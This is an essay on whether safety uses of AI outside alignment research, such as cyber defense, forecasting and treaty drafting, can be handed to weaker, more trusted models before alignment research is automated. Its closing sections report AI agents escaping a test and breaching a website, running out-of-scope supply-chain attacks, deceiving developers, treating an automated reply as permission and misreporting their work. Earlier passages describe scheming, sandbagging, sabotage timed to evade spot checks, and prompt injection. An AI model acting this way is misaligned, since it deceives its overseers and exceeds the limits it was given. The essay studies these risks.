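# Whether safety uses of AI outside alignment research need less capable systems

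## Two ways early AI could reduce risk

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry about catastrophe, especially that companies or governments could build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) and lose control of it. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. No one yet knows how to do this for a superintelligence.

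Many plans for solving the alignment problem rely on human researchers getting help from earlier AI systems, which could do valuable intellectual work but could not yet overpower the people in charge of them. These systems could do alignment research, which has received most of the discussion. They could also reduce risk in other ways, such as securing computer networks or helping rival governments reach an agreement.

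### Why people want the help

One reason is that there are few human safety researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers are rough, because the author made an educated guess for each organization after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that the author's figures for past years had risen with each revision, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. Even if it were twice as large, the workforce would be small for the problem, and the technical part of it grows by only about 21 percent a year.

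Meanwhile, AI has begun to speed up the development of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rises from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though the company adds that humans remain central to the work.

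Those companies were measuring themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, made a more independent estimate after working with Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. The main caveat, also reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, is that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment to an unusual degree. The exact size of the speed-up is therefore uncertain, but progress has fairly clearly accelerated.

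Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes the resulting problem as two feedback loops. (Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on these questions in a personal capacity.) In the capabilities loop, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the safety loop, safe access to AI improves society's ability to handle the next, more capable generation. If fast, plentiful AI labor drives the capabilities loop while safety work still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or developers might agree to slow down a great deal, but Carlsmith does not want to rely on either.

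Some people think AI labor will stay unhelpful or unsafe until alignment has made radical progress by other means. Carlsmith attributes a version of this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organization, which as of early 2024 wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

### Automating alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the thinking and experimenting. Today, AI systems grade other models' outputs during training and help researchers sort through experimental transcripts, but people still supply most of the ideas and decide what the results mean.

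The proposal to aim for full automation owes much to Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI. In March 2022, he published "A minimal viable product for alignment" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In startups, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. Leike suggested that researchers could build a system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research and use it to work on later systems, so they would not need to solve alignment once and for all.

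He thought this was easier than the full problem for a few reasons. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many more ideas in parallel. People often find it easier to judge an idea than to come up with one, so a researcher could ask for many proposals and keep the best. The system also would not need access to the open internet or perfect alignment, as long as it was helpful often enough. The drawback Leike saw was that a system good at alignment research might speed up ordinary machine learning research even more, because most of the daily work in experimental alignment research is similar to ordinary machine learning work.

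In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an early reader raised a different objection that others have repeated since. The reader pointed out that if developers optimize for research that looks promising to a human reviewer, they also reward research that merely misleads the reviewer.

In 2023 OpenAI adopted a version of the plan. Leike and Ilya Sutskever set up a "Superalignment" team, which aimed within four years to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike explains the reasoning at length in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 24).

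Two years later, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gave the most careful definition of the goal. It uses Leike's term, "alignment MVP", for an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. This is a higher bar than Leike's original wording, which asked only for a system that accelerates the research. Almost any other use of AI looks undemanding compared with Carlsmith's standard, but much less so compared with Leike's.

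Carlsmith argues for aiming at an alignment MVP rather than having humans work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence. An alignment MVP cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could itself do top-level alignment research safely and would therefore count as an MVP. Since weaker systems would probably qualify too, an MVP is plausibly much easier to build. Anyone who could have built an aligned superintelligence without an MVP's help should also succeed with it, and sooner. Carlsmith grants that someone could dispute how much easier an MVP is to build, for instance by holding that nearly all of the difficulty lies in making the automated researcher safe.

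The word "safely" carries a lot of weight in the definition, because an AI may be able to do a job and still not do it. Two terms describe the worst versions of this. Scheming is an AI hiding its aims and acting against its overseers in order to gain power. Sandbagging is an AI deliberately performing below its ability. A scheming AI that does alignment research might slip a subtle error into a safety test, or it might sandbag, handing over mediocre work while it could have produced a breakthrough. Carlsmith compares the situation to reviewing an employee's code. A review process that reliably finds honest mistakes may miss a bug that the employee planted with that very process in mind. (In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the day were scheming. His concern was with later ones.)

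Humans can also still supervise an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the separate point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in keeping the automated research safe or good. Before hand-off, an AI could do all the research while people read the results as they appear and step in when something looks wrong. In principle, this could continue even with AI researchers well above human level. How much supervision to keep would depend on how much safety it adds and how much it slows the research.

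### The other uses

Non-alignment safety uses of AI lower catastrophic risk through defense, evaluation, coordination, forecasting or strategic advice.

- An AI reads the code of a widely used program, finds a flaw that would let an intruder take over the machine, writes a patch and checks that the program still runs. Fewer such flaws mean fewer places where a rogue AI could copy itself or steal computing power.
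- Before a company releases a new model, an AI designs and runs hundreds of trials to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and then grades the answers.
- Two governments would each accept a limit on the training of very large models if they could be sure that the other was keeping to it. An AI drafts terms that both might sign, including a way for each side to inspect the other's chips without learning its secrets.
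- An AI estimates the probability that some company will train a model with a given dangerous ability by a given date. Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecast.
- A minister has a week to decide whether to restrict a model after a serious incident. An AI lays out the options, what each would probably lead to, and which facts the minister's staff should check first.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, sorts the promising applications more systematically, into three clusters. Epistemic applications, such as forecasting tools and systems that check facts at scale, help people see what is coming and think clearly about it. Coordination-enabling applications help groups with different interests act together, for example through automated negotiation or treaty inspections by an AI that both sides trust not to leak what it sees.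 Risk-targeted applications each deal with one particular danger.

Forethought lists automated alignment research, together with other technical safety research, as one of several applications in the risk-targeted cluster, alongside better information security and the monitoring of pandemic pathogens. Carlsmith covers much the same range of uses but considers automated alignment research the most important.

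The two families overlap in places, most obviously in model testing. Carlsmith classes it as evaluating risk, but he notes that it overlaps heavily with alignment research, since learning how to make a system safe is closely connected to learning how safe it is. Uses outside alignment research can also be dangerous. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power, and Carlsmith describes the military enforcement of limits on AI as one of the scariest applications on his list.

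### The question

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. A model can therefore fall far behind the frontier in two years, and by then its developers have had time to study it and learn where it fails.

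Do any safety uses of AI outside alignment research need less capable systems than automated alignment research does? If so, can developers give that work to weaker systems, which they have better grounds to trust, before any AI is ready to take over alignment research?

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems could greatly improve society's handling of the risk but could not, given reasonable precautions, disempower humanity. He briefly suggests that different uses might have different sweet spots, and that help with coordination perhaps requires less ability than alignment research. He credits a conversation with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt for this idea and does not develop it. Elsewhere he gives a partial reason to take it seriously: people can probably judge the results of forecasting or cybersecurity work more easily than those of the more philosophical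 kinds of alignment research.

The answer matters a good deal for planning. Forethought argues that when AI is improving fast, speeding up a protective application by even a few months could make it available before the danger it protects against. If weaker models are good enough to patch software or check treaties, every month they go unused is a loss, and the obstacles worth removing are a lack of money, a lack of data and institutional habit. In 2025, Forethought thought that around 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications.

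The order in which these capabilities arrive also affects when a slowdown would help most. Carlsmith suggests that if developers can pause only for a limited time, they get more from the pause once AI systems can do large amounts of safety work. If AI can help with negotiation and verification before it can help with alignment research, it could make a pause easier to agree on and so give the later alignment research more time.

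If these uses turn out to need frontier models, they carry the same danger of scheming and sandbagging as automated alignment research and become possible no earlier. They would then belong in a later phase of plans, such as Holden Karnofsky's, that divide the run-up to very powerful AI into phases. Carlsmith also lists premature effort among the practical risks, because people could spend scarce months trying to get useful work out of a model that is not quite good enough, when the next one would have done it easily.

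## What it means for a task to need less capability

Suppose a hospital wants an AI to find and patch flaws in the software on its network. Four conditions must hold before the hospital can hand over this work, and people who say that a task "needs less capability" than alignment research may be referring to any of them.

A task's capability threshold is the lowest level of ability at which an AI can do the task well enough to be useful. To patch software, for example, a model would have to understand how a large program works, find where an intruder could get in, and write a fix that doesn't break the rest of the program.

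The hospital also needs to trust the model, because a patching tool can change machines that patients depend on. A model is trusted if its developers have good grounds to believe that it is not working against them. The trust required depends on what the model can access. A scheming model that only writes reports for an engineer could leave out some of the flaws, while one that installs its own patches could put a back door in machines on every ward.

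Someone then has to check the patches. Checkability is how easily and reliably people or simple tools can tell good output from bad. An engineer can repeat the original attack to see whether it still works, and run the usual tests to see if the patch broke anything. Neither check would reveal a new flaw that the model had hidden in the patch. Trust and checkability can partly substitute for each other. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. The less a developer knows about a model's aims, the more the checks on its work have to catch.

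Lastly, the hospital has to start using the model. Adoption lag is the time between an AI becoming able to do a task and institutions using it for that task. The hospital may need to find the money, change a contract and satisfy its insurer. Forethought mentions that clumsy user interfaces, reputational problems and missing privacy systems can delay an application even when the underlying AI is good enough.

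The date of the handover depends on whichever condition comes last. If a good enough model comes out in January, the tests are ready in March, the developers have studied the model properly by June and the hospital signs a contract in December, then the handover happens in December. A better model in February would have made no difference. (Handing over a task is not the same as hand-off in Carlsmith's sense, since people can go on supervising.)

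So people can take years to start using AI for a task that old models could easily do, yet adopt it for a much harder task almost as soon as models can do it. Much alignment research happens inside companies that build AI, where the adoption lag is probably short. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October 2026 was worth $2,400 at list prices, up 62 percent in one month.

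### Assistance and full automation

The capability threshold also depends on how much of the task the AI is supposed to do. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is an example. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI mainly assists with research at the company rather than contributing fully autonomously. If METR is right about the cause of the speed-up, AI can make a large difference to research long before it can replace the researchers.

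AI company employees have trouble judging the size of that difference. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

The capability needed varies from task to task, even within one field. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. It therefore makes little sense to look for a single level of ability at which AI can do AI research or alignment research.

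This makes it easy to compare tasks unfairly by accident. If someone compares Carlsmith's alignment MVP with an AI that helps a security engineer, much of the difference in required capability comes from comparing full automation with assistance. By Leike's looser standard, some current models arguably already qualify as alignment MVPs. A fair comparison keeps the human share of the work about the same for both tasks.

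Moving from assistance to automation can also take longer than you would expect from the falling number of errors. A researcher at METR (2026) pointed out in January that an AI which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each intervention takes more work.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

Some tasks require a fixed level of capability. A model that can translate a draft treaty accurately will translate it just as well after a stronger model is released.

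When a task has a relative threshold, the capability it needs rises with that of the attacker, rival or system under test. A network defender who could keep out last year's attackers may fail against this year's, and an AI that tests other models for dangerous abilities has to notice when a more capable model is deliberately underperforming. An older model is good enough for such tasks only if it can do them while somewhat less capable than its opponent or the model it is testing.

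Many jobs include both tasks that need a fixed amount of skill and tasks that need more as attackers improve. A software defender, for example, may have to patch every flaw on a published list and also find the flaws that next year's attackers will find. Showing that a weak model does useful defensive work today therefore would not show that it will still be useful when attackers have better tools.

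### The argument step by step

The case for handing over non-alignment safety uses first goes like this:

1. These uses demand less skill than automated alignment research.
2. People can check the results more easily.
3. Weaker models are easier to trust than stronger ones.
4. So developers and institutions can hand over these uses earlier than they can hand over alignment research.
5. Doing so early matters, because the protection could arrive before the danger does, or could buy time for alignment research.

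The argument depends less on premise 1 than it seems to, because defense could still go first if it took exactly as much skill as alignment research but was much easier to check. Premises 1 to 3 cover capability, checkability and trust, but not adoption, so step 4 also needs the assumption that hospitals, governments and power companies will start using AI before the lead disappears.

Relative thresholds weaken premise 3. If a job always requires a model close to the frontier, weaker models cannot do it, however trustworthy they are. Premise 5 depends on the size of the lead. Being able to patch software two years before anyone can automate alignment research could change a great deal, but a lead of two weeks would probably change very little.

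The premises can also hold for some uses and not others, and the argument has practical value even if it works for only a few.

### Measuring ability by task length

To estimate how large the lead is, we need a common scale for very different tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known candidate, METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A 50 percent horizon of two hours means the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the model would usually work for much less than two hours.

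METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

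where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. To find the 80 percent horizon, set p to 0.8. If b is 1, the answer is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would have an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

The real gap between the two horizons is uncertain because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Together, these changes could narrow the gap by up to a factor of three.

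A model with a 50 percent success rate on a group of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Which success rate matters depends on how easily the results can be checked. If a quick test catches every bad patch, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the engineer can throw away the failures and try again. An adviser that is right half the time is close to worthless if nobody can tell its good advice from its bad. The METR researcher wrote in the January note that some tasks that are hard to verify and where reliability is critical would need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. METR cannot yet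 measure horizons at 99 percent, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

Horizons have grown exponentially, so people describe the trend by its doubling time. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. In a table published in January, METR (2026) gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

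Later readings are closer to four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that figure for METR's plot before its November update. For the updated plot, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information's figure of about 3.6 months.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the variation. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, compared with 89 days for the newer set, even though the two sets overlap heavily. Measurements of individual models are even less precise. The January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, and METR later corrected an error that affected its estimates.

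The scale is least reliable for long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, with the rest estimated. Cheating also complicates the measurements. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to exploit the tests.

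*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. These should help at the top of the scale, though according to the rest of the title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

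### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the conditions interact and are not a forecast. Suppose a useful defensive task takes a skilled person four hours, and a useful alignment project takes 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work. The alignment project is about 42 times as long, or 5.4 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models can do the defensive task about 21.5 months before they can do the alignment project.

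Delays that affect only the defensive side shorten its lead. If developers need six months to establish that they can trust the model with other people's networks, and institutions need another 12 months to adopt it, the lead falls to 3.5 months. With a doubling time of 89 days, the lead starts at only about 15.7 months, and the same delays put alignment research first by a little over two months.

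The subtraction assumes that institutions wait for the developers to vouch for the model before they start preparing. If they prepare in the meantime, only the 12-month delay counts.

| Doubling time | Lead for defense with no delays | Lead if the two delays overlap | Lead if one delay follows the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 34.7 months | 22.7 months | 16.7 months |
| 4 months | 21.5 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
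| 89 days | 15.7 months | 3.7 months | −2.3 months |

Faster progress shrinks the lead because it shortens the time between any two levels of ability, while contracts and security reviews take about as long as before. This is a problem for the argument, since early protection seems most valuable when progress is fast. Institutions could therefore gain more from preparing in advance than from a better model.

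The example is unfavorable to defense in one respect, because it assumes that developers trust an automated alignment researcher as soon as it can do the work. That is doubtful given how much damage a scheming one could do. If alignment research also needed a six-month trust period, the lead at four months per doubling would rise back to 9.5 months, even with the delays in sequence.

Other changes hurt defense. If the defensive task requires 80 percent reliability and alignment research only 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is a quarter as long, defense is delayed by two doublings, or eight months. That would reverse the order in the four-month case with consecutive delays. Alignment research could be delayed instead if it needs the higher reliability because its mistakes are harder to spot.

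The calculation also treats the defensive threshold as fixed. If a defender instead needs a model with at least a quarter of the attacker's time horizon, it can use one that is two doublings behind. That model would be eight months old if time horizons double every four months, or about six months old if they double every 89 days. Developers would have to establish trust in the model, and institutions would have to deploy it, within that period. With a 12-month adoption lag, the model would fall below the threshold before the hospital started using it.

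### Task length and judgment

A bigger problem is that the example puts both tasks on one scale, even though time horizons differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, almost the entire gap between the defensive task and the alignment project. If the hospital's defensive work involves a lot of clicking through old programs, this difference alone could eliminate the lead.

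Messy research could shift the comparison the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These task lengths are 41 and 33 times shorter than those he extrapolates from benchmarks. The ratios are rough because Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and infers the benchmark task lengths from a general index of AI ability.

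If all work is harder than the benchmarks by a similar factor, both dates in the example come later by the same amount and the lead doesn't change. But if alignment research is messy in this way and the defensive task is tidy, the lead for defense grows by about five doublings.

The tasks used to measure the time horizon are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but much of the difficulty in research is in deciding which question is worth asking or noticing that an impressive result does not mean what it seems to. An experienced researcher might do this in ten minutes, so the length of the task is a poor measure of its difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have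 sped up as much. A forecast based on a single doubling time could therefore be too optimistic about the alignment project.

METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving, at least at evaluation design. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

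Weakness at philosophical arguments makes models less useful for the more conceptual kinds of alignment research, which supports premise 1. But designing evaluations is one of the non-alignment uses that weaker models are supposed to handle first.

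## Whether the work is easier to check and weaker models easier to trust

Premise 2 is that people can check defense, forecasting and similar work more easily than they can check alignment research. Whether this is true depends on how people judge each kind of work, and Carlsmith sorts research on that basis.

In what he calls "number-go-up" domains, checking the work mainly means seeing whether a measurement improved. For example, when a developer trains a language model to predict internet text, a single number measures how inaccurate the predictions are. Much of the work of making AI more capable is like this, and so is some alignment work, such as reducing how often a model cheats on programming tests.

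Normal science takes more judgment. A biologist reading a colleague's paper asks whether the experiment was well designed and whether another explanation fits the data. Scientists still agree fairly often, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields that lack these have more trouble reaching agreement. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments and have to argue over existing data.

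Carlsmith calls research conceptual when people can check it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

Some alignment research is empirical, meaning that experiments can test it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as defining what an agent is, working out how a future system might go wrong, and assembling the overall argument that a system is safe to use. Specialists disagree a great deal about which conceptual work is good. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer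 Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another leading researcher, and still couldn't tell who was right.

In the first appendix to his essay, Carlsmith says he is generally less worried about evaluation failures in forecasting, cybersecurity and the design of chips that monitor computing power than in alignment research, because he thinks conceptual alignment research is unusually hard to judge. He also thinks a shortage of data is an especially serious problem in alignment, a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. Developers can train a model to patch software using decades of published flaws and fixes. They have much less data for training one to draft treaties about AI, since governments have signed plenty of treaties but hardly any about AI.

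The comparison is much closer for empirical alignment research. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they can biology or physics. It has some advantages, because researchers can run experiments at computer speed, look inside the models, and often use less computing power than capabilities research needs. A claim about how often a model cheats may be easier to check than a patch for a hospital network, because the patch might fail only on one old machine.

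Premise 2 therefore gives the other uses a clear advantage over conceptual alignment research but little or none over empirical alignment research. It also gives them an advantage over an alignment MVP, which by definition has to do the conceptual work too. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an MVP mainly through empirical research, without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, the alignment research that developers need first is also the easiest to check.

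### A patch, a forecast and a treaty

Suppose an intruder can crash a hospital's booking system by sending it a file name too long for the memory set aside to hold it. An AI writes a patch that rejects names of more than 200 characters. The original attack now fails, and the system passes all its usual tests. But the system sets aside only 200 bytes for the name, and an accented letter can take two bytes. A name of 150 such letters would get past the patch and overflow the memory again.

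An ordinary review might miss this flaw, but all the evidence is in the code. An engineer could find it by sending the program millions of random file names, and a second AI might find it by reading the patch. If the program is small enough, someone can even prove that no file name will overflow the memory. Good checking takes money and skill, and reviewers lose time to false alarms, but they don't have to wait ten years or settle a philosophical dispute.

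How much the tests reveal still depends on who wrote the patch, because a programmer who knows the tests in advance can look for a gap in them. Carlsmith gives factoring as a rare case in which a check works regardless of the source. If someone claims to have found the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check by multiplying them together, even if they don't trust that person.

Forecasts about the near future seem easy to check because anyone can score them once the date has passed. Suppose a model gives each of 100 unrelated events next month a 10 percent chance, when the true chance is 20 percent. About 20 of them will happen instead of 10. Luck would usually move the count by only three or four, so the mistake will normally be obvious to the developer by the end of that month. But if the questions are about the next ten years, the score arrives long after the decision that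 the forecasts were supposed to inform.

For this reason Carlsmith counts futurism as conceptual research, even though events will eventually settle many of its questions. In the appendix he is optimistic about forecasting, but that optimism fits a forecast for next month much better than one for the next decade.

Developers can partly get around the delay. Carlsmith suggests asking models about events that took place after their training data ends or, at much greater expense, training a model only on data up to an earlier date. If a model had seen nothing written after 2015, developers could ask it to forecast the following decade and score its answers the same day. They can also check whether models that do well on one-month questions do well on one-year questions, as evidence about ten-year questions. That evidence is weaker if the next decade will be very unlike the last one, for example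 because someone builds a superintelligence. It is of little use against a scheming model that forecasts honestly until a question matters to its plans.

A treaty can be even harder to check, because a flaw in it may not show for years. Suppose two governments let inspectors into each other's data centers at 48 hours' notice, unless a site is temporarily unsafe to visit. For years neither government uses the exception, and the clause seems to work. Then, during a border standoff, both declare their largest data centers unsafe, and inspections stop just when each side most wants to know what the other is training.

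A careful lawyer might notice the exception, and AI systems that play the two governments in simulated crises might exploit it. Treaty drafts are also easier to check than alignment research in one respect, because each government has its own experts and a strong motive to look for loopholes that favor the other side. But nobody can run the real crisis in advance, and a simulation depends on assumptions about how frightened leaders behave. This makes the political side of treaty design hard to check, much like conceptual research, but engineers can test the inspection equipment in a laboratory.

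Mistakes in a treaty may also be impossible to undo. Carlsmith makes a similar point about alignment research. Developers can try again after a failed training run, but if they rely on a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe, they may not get another chance.

### When the model may be an opponent

Carlsmith thinks scheming is a broadly similar concern for alignment research and for the other safety uses. Sabotage and sandbagging are harder to get away with where people can check the work well, so cybersecurity keeps some of its advantage. But reviewers need higher standards than usual. Scientists have a good record of judging each other's work, but Carlsmith points out that they have rarely done so while colleagues were trying to sabotage the work. Comparisons between fields also become less reliable, because a schemer might work hard at one kind of task and hold back on another.

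The other damage a schemer could do depends on its job. A forecaster only needs to read material and write down probabilities, while an AI that enforces limits on AI development by military means might control weapons. Carlsmith singles out this military use as potentially unusually dangerous.

Some people worry that alignment research is especially risky because it requires models to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith accepts this as a reason to prefer giving AI narrower scientific work, other things being equal. But it is a much weaker reason to prefer the safety uses discussed here, because network defense is computer security and an AI that helps with negotiations has to understand psychology and game theory.

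How much a check tells a reviewer also depends on how capable the model is. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect probably couldn't invent such a good story. A superintelligence could easily invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer can rely more on a clear explanation of a patch if a fairly weak model wrote it. Using weaker models therefore makes the work easier to check, in addition to any direct reason to trust them.

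### How capable a trusted model can be

According to premise 3, weaker models are easier to trust. A model that can't plan a long deception can't carry one out, and developers have usually had more time to study an older model. How much this advantage matters depends on how capable models can become before developers lose their grounds for trusting them.

That limit will probably be well above the ability of current models, but it could turn out to be close to it. Developers might keep building more powerful systems without being able to rule out that those systems are scheming, in which case the best trusted model at the most dangerous time would be similar to one that exists now. This is more plausible if very powerful AI arrives soon, since researchers would have less time to improve their methods for detecting scheming.

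If the limit stays near the present level, trusted models could keep doing the fixed-threshold jobs they can already do, but would fall further behind in jobs with a relative threshold. Developers would also want the same models for other purposes, including monitoring stronger systems and taking part in alignment experiments that a hostile model could spoil.

### Betrayal and error

A loyal model can still make mistakes. Suppose one writes patches for hospitals, and 2 percent contain a serious error. An engineer who carefully inspects 200 patches at random has about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one bad patch, and will get a rough idea of how often the model fails. Now suppose a scheming model sabotages one patch in 10,000, choosing the machine where the sabotage would do the most harm. The same inspection has about a 2 percent chance of finding the sabotage, and no chance if the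 model can tell which patches the engineer will inspect.

This favors a loyal, weaker model if the hospital can tolerate its error rate. However, its mistakes can also affect many hospitals. If thousands use the same model, an attacker who learns what it tends to miss can look for the same gap in all of them.

Weaker models can also give false reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to take control of its research systems. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A company that had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone might have concluded that it was secure. The model would have misled the company badly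 without any disloyalty. (Zero Energy had no human defenders, and an error in its setup gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI intended, so real networks may be harder to break into.)

Outsiders can also make a well-aligned model act against its users. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a comment in a program. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to these attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company is right, a hospital might reasonably prefer the newer model for reading files from strangers, even if it trusted the older model's aims more.

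### How models behaved in 2026

Much of the worrying behavior in 2026 fell between plain error and clear betrayal. In July, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test and breached Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. A model that oversteps its authority in order to finish a task may have no hidden aim, but its users still can't rely on it to stay within limits.

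AISI ran simulated security tests to see whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that were outside the test's scope. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and the attacks touched no real systems.

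These rates partly measure ability, because a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, whereas a human supervisor could have refused. But Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took the reply as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still completed occasional attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

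On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model showed more deceptive behavior in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reported its work to users.

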